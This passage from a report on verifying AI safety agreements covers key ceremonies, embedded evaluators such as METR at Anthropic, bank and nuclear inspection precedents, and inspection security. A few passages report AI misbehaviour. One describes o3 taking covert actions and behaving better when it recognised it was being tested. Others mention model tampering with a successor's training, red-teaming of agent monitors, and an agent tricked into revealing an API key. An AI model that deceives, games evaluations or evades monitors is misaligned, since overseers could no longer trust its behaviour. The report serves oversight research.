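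The best-known example protects the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers detect forged translations, and the chain of signatures ends in a single root key. The nonprofit organisation ICANN keeps this key at two secure sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, a group meets at one of them:

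1. Staff check everyone's identity and escort them through a series of locked doors. No one can enter the ceremony room alone.
2. Two employees each open a different safe. One safe holds the device that stores the root key and erases it if anyone tampers with the device. The other holds deposit boxes with smartcards.
3. Volunteers from the internet community open their own boxes with metal keys that they have brought from home. They compare the numbers on the sealed bags inside with the records of the last ceremony. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must take part.
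4. Three smartcards activate the device. The group confirms, by comparing hashes, that it has received the right file from Verisign, the company that makes the routine signatures.
5. The device signs the keys that Verisign will use over the following months.
6. The group seals the equipment in new numbered bags and signs a log. ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the recordings.

If each of the seven volunteers independently had a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be 2.6 percent. If each had an 80 percent chance of being able to attend, at least three could attend 99.5 percent of the time. But one problem can affect everyone at once. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so several entrusted their keys to ICANN staff and watched by video. The group signed enough keys for nine months instead of three.

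Several AI proposals would stop one party from acting alone, though none of those described here includes such a ceremony:

- **Starting a training run.** Under MIRI's draft, a developer could start a medium-sized run only if the coalition's authorities approved and monitored it.
- **Disabling chips.** The draft lets its Executive Council switch off chips remotely if nobody can verify their use. Since the council decides by consensus, both powers would have to agree. Baker and colleagues similarly want several parties to approve enforcement through hardware.
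- **Using model weights.** For AI in weapons, Harack and colleagues sketch a speculative scheme in which both sides encrypt a model, so that neither can unlock it alone. The host would then load it into the weapon at a facility that both have checked.

Companies already use a simpler version. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people. Both people can be Anthropic employees, so the rule protects against a lone thief but gives outsiders no assurance about the company.

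As with the root key, the two governments could keep the key that changes the restrictions on AI chips in a jointly guarded room. Letting any three of seven holders use the key would be a poor rule for rivals, because with the seats split four to three, either side could use it alone. Requiring two holders from each side would prevent that, but either side could then block an urgent change by keeping its holders away.

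### The cost to staff

MIRI's draft treaty forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation and imprisonment. It would also void any confidentiality agreement that forbade a report, and offer whistleblowers asylum and safe passage. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. A second violation might not deter a government that was already hiding a forbidden project, so the promise of asylum is probably worth more than the ban on retaliation, though asylum helps only those who can reach a border.

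Whistleblower protection is uncertain in democracies too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a US government project to build human-level AI, reports that the government's whistleblower office calls the legal protection of internal dissent channels "untested". One proposal would replace the current test of a "substantial and specific danger" with a reasonable belief that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That would suit AI, where an engineer may see a serious risk without being able to show that harm is likely.

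The ban on research would also put interviewees in legal danger. Under the US Constitution, people can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. If restricted research were a crime, the people who knew most about it would have the best reason to stay silent, unless prosecutors promised not to use their answers. Restrictions on publishing could face a free-speech challenge. MIRI notes that American courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

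Some proposed methods would intrude on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. Scher lists monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where staff may not bring their phones, and research into better lie detectors. The US National Research Council found in 2003 that the evidence did not support polygraphs as a reliable screening tool. If violators are rare, even a much better test would mostly flag innocent people. For example, if 10 of 5,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a test that caught 80 percent of violators and wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else would flag 8 violators and 499 innocent people. Scher thinks weak signals could still prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing lie-detection technology because governments could abuse it, and the number of innocent people flagged in this example also supports that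 decision.

Harack and colleagues doubt that constant surveillance of staff would work. The host could not prove that the monitored staff were the only people able to break the rules, and the collected data would be very valuable to spies. Liberal countries would also find it politically difficult to severely limit where researchers travel and whom they meet. Harack and colleagues would focus instead on monitoring chips, which are easier to count than people who might have relevant knowledge.

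MIRI accepts that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers but argues that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of ten people or fewer. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and it does not justify every method on the list. A protected reporting channel intrudes very little on staff who have nothing to report, whereas monitoring software watches them all day. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

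## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

Evaluators embedded in an AI company work near its staff for weeks, rather than meeting them for an hour or two as an interviewer would. They don't have to rely only on what staff choose to mention, and they can read documents that nobody would have thought to bring to an interview. AI companies began to allow embedded evaluators on a serious scale only in 2026, so the record is short, but it includes one substantial assessment, by the nonprofit METR at Anthropic.

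### Amodei's pledge and the terms of access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up with what the models could do. He proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess models during training. He said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent, though the only guarantee of this is Anthropic's own promise.

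The pledge came just after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan within hours, and suggests that it may last because it could help the companies avoid legislation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

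Anthropic announced the terms of METR's placement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. It also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

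METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens for running Anthropic's models. In its first large assessment, it used the tokens mostly to analyse data. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months.

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories it set in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. Its examples were customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models (Сизов 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

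### Eleven weeks of evidence

METR's main test of the method had begun a month before the pledge. METR kept the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 person-weeks of work. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, a company's models could improve faster than its safety measures.

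The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, and forecasts for a future model. The main measure was an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier period |
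|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times as fast, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure in the last row may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. It also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. The team was not unanimous on the main conclusion, and the figures cover only well-specified tasks that someone can grade.

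An outsider could have done some of this from public data, but less well. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that the rate of progress stayed the same apart from a single jump with the Mythos model. The public models alone could be read that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which is the only useful date for a model the company never released.

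The internal data also kept the team from relying too heavily on what people told it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run.

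Reading records has its own limits. Brinsa reports that METR didn't ask for or get access to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test results for them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, adds that an AI agent's performance depends on the software around the model, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights.

Embedded evaluators have done more hands-on work in shorter visits. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

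### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of the assessment, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially by keeping it from competitors.

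METR could say where redactions mattered, but readers still have to trust its judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thinks the report was worthwhile despite them, and he wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

Later reports may lose less to redaction, because the October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, whereas in this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The effect will depend on how Anthropic interprets those categories, since many facts about training also reveal something about a model's design. A referee trusted by both sides could read the full text and settle disputes without publishing anything.

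A more worrying change came halfway through, when Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. There may have been a harmless reason, but a promise to slow down is largely a promise about where computing power goes, so anyone who wanted to verify Amodei's promise would need this information.

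The assessment did expose a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had published. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nothing in the public report was plainly false, so only someone with both versions could have noticed the problem.

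METR also disagreed about what the figures meant. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The review may have prompted the announcement, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

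### Apollo Research's case for earlier access

Apollo Research, a British evaluator that studies deception by AI models, has argued for years that outside evaluators get access to models too late. Its *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies use their most capable models internally, sometimes for months before release, and increasingly to do AI research. A test just before release therefore misses the period in which a badly behaved model could do some of the worst damage, such as by tampering with the training of its successor.

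Apollo's experiment with OpenAI gives another reason. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made it behave better. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

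An evaluator who sees only the finished model gets the 0.4 percent figure but has little way to interpret it. An evaluator with access during development could test snapshots from before and after the training, read the model's reasoning, and find out whether the bad behaviour or the awareness of tests changed first. Amodei's pledge reflects much of this argument, since it covers the training process as well as completed models.

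Early access has drawbacks. A result for a half-trained model may be out of date within weeks, and the evaluator learns far more of the company's secrets. The company may also use the evaluator's findings to adjust the training. This is partly why evaluators are there, but a model that has learned from their tests may pass the next round without being any safer. Evaluators would have to keep some tests secret, even from the company staff they work beside.

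### Is METR independent enough?

The harshest critic of the arrangement, the blogger SE Gyges, concluded four days after the pledge that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026).

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. There are financial ties too. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding back to it through the RAND Corporation, a research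 institute. The tokens METR receives, worth millions of dollars, are also a form of payment, whatever METR uses them for.

Transluce, one of the four organisations inside OpenAI, is in a similar position to METR. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. People who have the money and interest to fund this work often earned that money at AI companies.

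METR has responded mainly with disclosure. It reported that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the text. The November findings were also critical. Gyges wrote before they appeared, and the charge that METR would be too friendly to criticise Anthropic now looks weaker.

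The charge about authority looks stronger. METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, and Anthropic has thousands. More importantly, Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. For example, when the check on computing power was cancelled, METR could report the change but could not insist on finishing the check. METR had disclaimed the role of auditor in earlier years, and the comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors came from Amodei.

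The risk to the company is leaks. METR (2026) has reported two security incidents this year but believes neither exposed sensitive information.

### Bank examiners

Examiners have worked inside large American banks for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of resident examiners at the largest ones. By law, they may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find unsafe practices, the OCC can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. Banks cannot refuse the examiners, because accepting them is a condition of being a bank.

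Several rules are meant to keep examiners from growing too close to the banks they examine. The OCC moves the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. A senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank he or she recently supervised.

These rules have not prevented capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's team found that staff deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person said they had seen capture set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 after she refused to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. She had secretly recorded about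 46 hours of meetings, in which colleagues sounded reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had fired her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

Having many evaluators on site doesn't guarantee much either. In 2012, the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost about $6.2 billion. A US Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trading portfolio out of reports to the regulator, and that the OCC had tolerated incomplete reports. The OCC had the power to demand the missing reports but didn't use it firmly enough. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, so the OCC had roughly one examiner for every 4,000. If we assume Anthropic has 4,000 employees, its six evaluators amount to about one for every 670. By that measure METR is better staffed than the OCC was, which suggests that Gyges is right to worry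 less about headcount than about independence.

Bank examiners also keep almost everything secret. Banks are not allowed to publish their examination reports or ratings, partly because doing so could start a run. METR, by contrast, has no power to punish Anthropic, so its influence depends on what it can publish, and each redaction reduces that influence.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

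American nuclear plants are a closer precedent for giving evaluators employee-like access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and normally keeps at least two at each operating site. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, sit in on planning meetings and come in at night when something goes wrong. NRC regulations require the operator to give them an office and immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is on the way.

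That last rule would be more complicated to apply at an AI company. The company's logs record which internal documents an evaluator reads, so managers could see what interests the evaluator without being told. To copy the nuclear rule, a company would have to keep those logs away from the teams under review.

The NRC lets an inspector stay at one plant for up to seven years. Operators' fees fund nearly all of the agency's budget, but the NRC hires the inspectors, sets their salaries and chooses where they go. As in Gujarat's reformed audit scheme, the companies being inspected pay for the inspectors but don't choose them. When the inspectors find a serious problem, the NRC can increase its inspections, fine the operator or order a shutdown.

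Evaluators who stay for a long time risk becoming too close to the company, but those who stay briefly spend a larger share of their time learning their way around. If an evaluator needs two weeks to learn where a company keeps its records, that is less than 1 percent of a five-year posting, 18 percent of METR's 11 weeks and a third of Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI. AI companies change their tools so quickly that an evaluator who returned after a year away might have to start again.

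On-site presence has also failed at nuclear plants. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had developed over years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked on the site. NRC headquarters had suspected that plants of this type might have cracks and had drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the plant run until February. The agency's Inspector General later found that the NRC had allowed the delay partly to limit the owner's financial losses. The leniency came from headquarters, so rotating the resident inspectors would not have prevented it.

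### What happened when the examiners left

Failures like these are easier to find than cases where an examiner's presence made a bank behave well, because people rarely write about the latter. That effect is also hard to measure. Regulators send more examiners to troubled banks, so a simple comparison could make examiners look harmful.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), found a way around this in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. They studied savings and loan associations, which are savings banks that mainly made home loans. In 1983, the regional office that supervised those in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas. About three-quarters of the supervisory staff declined to go, and the number of examinations fell by roughly a third. The rules on lending and capital stayed the same.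 The change was a natural experiment because the savings banks had not caused it.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the change in the affected district with the change elsewhere:

effect of less supervision = change in the affected district − change in other districts

To use invented figures, if annual growth rose by 10 percentage points in the affected district and by 4 points elsewhere, the loss of examiners would account for the 6-point difference. In the real data, the savings banks that lost their examiners grew faster, moved into riskier property lending and relied more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and their failures cost more.

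Texas also had an oil and property boom and crash in those years, so the result depends on how well the comparison group captures what would have happened anyway. The government had also recently loosened the rules for savings banks, giving them unusual freedom to take risks. Even so, this is better evidence that examiners' presence affects behaviour than the case histories are. It supports government inspectors more than the arrangement at Anthropic, because the savings banks were reacting to the absence of people who could have restrained them.

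### Voluntary promises and legal duties

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. The companies agreed to let "independent auditors" assess whether their AI systems work as intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

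The accord had no deadlines at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some with the government's AI task force in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. No deadline requires the auditors to finish any work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, then show the auditor very little for a year. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

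The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and METR's estimate implies that AI would make about three years of progress at the old rate in that time.

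California's existing law, Senate Bill 53, relies more on documents than on visits. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The paper also concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

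| | Who enters | What they may see | Who can remove them | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff of a nonprofit | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic | METR publishes, with redactions |
| White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company | Review by a board committee; no legal penalty |
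| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Models and work inside the company | Presumably the regulator | The government could block the model |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Nobody, as a matter of routine | Published frameworks and incident reports | Does not apply | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |

A law guaranteeing evaluators access would stop a company from dismissing one who asked awkward questions, but an administration might do so instead. It could also keep the findings from the public, as critics fear may happen at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Fixed terms for evaluators and a duty to publish their findings would help here too.

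Stationing government staff permanently inside AI companies would also require a firmer legal basis than a warrant for a single inspection. Banks and nuclear plants need a licence to operate, and the government makes inspection a condition of the licence. American AI developers need no such licence today, but Congress could create one for the largest developers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. Public money would answer some of Gyges's complaints about who pays, but it would do little to stop Anthropic from ending the evaluators' access unless the company also agreed to give up that right.

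## Protecting secrets and privacy during inspections

Anyone who sees enough of an AI company to judge whether it keeps a commitment will probably also see information worth stealing. Anthropic says it admits evaluators instead of publishing everything itself because some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The stakes are higher for governments. Harack and colleagues call the problem the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

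| What an inspection can expose | Who might want it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival states, competitors, criminals | Run the model themselves, without the developer's safeguards |
| Training methods | Rival states, competitors | Build a similar model sooner and more cheaply |
| Users' data | Governments, blackmailers | Read conversations about health, politics or business |
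| Site layout | Saboteurs, armed forces | Find the weak points in the power, cooling and guarding |
| Staff records | Intelligence services, recruiters | Pick out people to bribe, threaten or hire |

Some of these secrets, such as the locations of data centres, matter less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues point out that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

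### Espionage through the UN inspections in Iraq

Hosts have good reason to suspect inspectors of spying. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq's weapons programmes in the 1990s, eventually monitored more than 300 sites with cameras and other equipment. At first, inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relay stations sent the pictures to Baghdad almost immediately.

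American technicians built and maintained the relays. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* that these technicians were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the stations. The antennas intercepted microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and these messages had little to do with banned weapons. The US government reportedly hid the operation from UNSCOM's two successive heads, but the CIA told their American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts that coincided with flights by American spy planes, but they couldn't find the source.

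Gellman relied on unnamed officials and on documents describing the operation, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny it. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's former head, didn't believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have recognised anything that didn't belong.

According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the US government did acknowledge a separate operation, in which it installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services. It said UNSCOM had asked for this. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the information that concerned disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that the information helped the United States choose targets for its airstrikes in December 1998.

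Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, before these reports appeared, so they didn't cause the break, but they made it harder to repair. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that some UN officials feared the uproar would endanger other disarmament work. In March 1999, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December with a body that employed its own inspectors, but Iraq didn't admit them until November 2002.

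An AI inspectorate's equipment would be an even better place to hide a listening device than a camera relay was. A spy could at best put the relay near the signals of interest, but a network tap sits on the cable that carries the host's secrets.

### The security incidents at METR

An inspectorate can also lose secrets through carelessness. In March 2026 a researcher at METR ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. A bug in the app silently disabled the login, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, a code that gives a program access to a company's models. METR (2026) later disclosed that the attacker used credits worth about $600,000 over the next three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use the models heavily, and because the developer had supplied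 the credits free, so there was no bill.

In May, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to reach unreleased models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving them access. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher reported the flaw. The hackers had tried the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any data.

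The theft in March could have been much worse, but the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the stolen key worked only for public models. This separation was deliberate. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published a month before the theft, describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those evaluating it can see what it writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions. The document also lists possible slips, including meeting titles on room-booking screens and bets on public prediction markets.

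Such rules make an evaluator's work slower and less open. Colleagues who might spot mistakes in an evaluation may not be allowed to see it. Staff who know from confidential access that one company is far behind another can't say so in public. After the tip in May, METR also had to shut down nearly all its public services and cut its own staff off from sensitive data while it investigated.

The hackers in METR's case seemed to want money. A treaty inspectorate would hold the secrets of several rival states and companies, so it would have to expect attacks from intelligence agencies.

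### Lists, escorts and searches

Treaties usually give the host some say over who inspects it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states receive the names of proposed inspectors and have 30 days to reject any of them. A state can also object to an inspector later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from that team. This stops a host from using objections to delay a visit.

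The inspectorate loses some of its best candidates because of the list, since many AI specialists have worked for companies that the host considers rivals, and a suspicious host could reject all of them. Vetting also misses people with a good cover story. Iraq knew that Americans were maintaining the relay stations, but a list of names wouldn't have revealed who else they worked for. The UN panel's remedy, hiring staff instead of borrowing them, makes inspectors less dependent on their governments, but the inspectorate then has to pay for specialists that a government might have lent it.

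Escorts accompany the inspectors everywhere on the site, as they have for decades in nuclear arms control. Their presence makes it much harder for an inspector to plant a device or enter a room that is off-limits. But five inspectors who want to work separately need five escorts, and a host can slow the visit by providing only two. Escorts also learn which racks and documents interest the inspectors, so a host with something to hide can anticipate what they will ask about next.

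Bans on phones, laptops and storage drives guard against the easiest way to steal a model, which is to carry it out. Baker and colleagues propose that the host search people for storage devices as they leave the computer room. Harack and colleagues note that smaller electronics are easier to hide, so such searches are getting harder. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors bring approved equipment, which the host may examine on arrival, and they can ask the host's staff to take photographs for them.

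Without their own devices, inspectors work more slowly and can't easily consult colleagues at headquarters. Suppose that copying a serial number by hand takes two minutes longer than scanning it. For three pairs of inspectors who check 300 chips, the ban adds more than three hours:

300 × 2 ÷ 3 = 200 minutes

An approved scanner would save this time, but then the host has to be sure that the scanner only scans.

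### Equipment that both sides can trust

A host may worry that the inspectorate's power meter contains a transmitter. If the host supplies the meter instead, the inspectorate may worry that it gives false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree on one simple, public design, perhaps develop it together, and watch the factory that makes it. The host would then scan every device and take apart a random sample. It could also keep the devices disconnected from the internet, so that they can't easily send data to the inspectorate or receive a command to sabotage the site.

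The random sample works because the supplier doesn't know which copies the other side will open. Suppose a supplier builds ten copies of a meter. The other side picks one at random to install and takes some of the others apart. A supplier who rigs a single copy has a 10 percent chance that the other side installs it, however many of the others it opens. If the other side opens only one, the supplier does better to rig five. The chance that the installed copy is rigged and the opened one is clean is then:

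5/10 × 5/9 = 28 percent

If the other side opens five copies, the supplier's best chance falls back to 10 percent. Opening more than five doesn't reduce it further, so the parties would have to build more copies to lower it.

This means the inspectorate must buy at least six devices for every one it uses, since a device that someone has taken apart can no longer be trusted. It also cannot keep the design secret, and knowing the design may help a cheat find weaknesses.

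Opening a device helps only if the technicians recognise what they find. If Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly took apart relay stations without noticing the antennas hidden inside. A modern chip is far harder to examine than an antenna.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. In the AI version, secure computers would rerun a data centre's workloads and release a short verdict. Baker and colleagues report that, in early trials, the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, on chips with security features of this kind. They expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

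Both sides have to trust the device. The host needs to know that nothing except the light gets out, and the inspector needs to know that the green light reflects a real measurement, even though the host has probably had the device since the last visit. A more complicated device is harder for either side to trust. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) notes that the host can tamper with electronic barriers and the inspector can use them to snoop, and that engineers have struggled to build one that both sides trust.

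The barrier prevents inspectors from seeing why a test failed. A red light could mean cheating, a worn-out sensor or a wrong setting, and to find out which, they have to ask for the data that the barrier hides.

### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear scientists have looked for a way to verify warheads without measuring anything secret. If states agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the warheads they see are real, but a detailed measurement would reveal how a warhead works. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that fear of such leaks has prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than 50 years.

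Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) proposes a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Their earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If the two buckets hold equal numbers, so did the bags, and Bob still doesn't know how many marbles were in them.

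The warhead version compares a suspect item with a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine. It uses a beam of neutrons and small detectors in which passing neutrons create bubbles:

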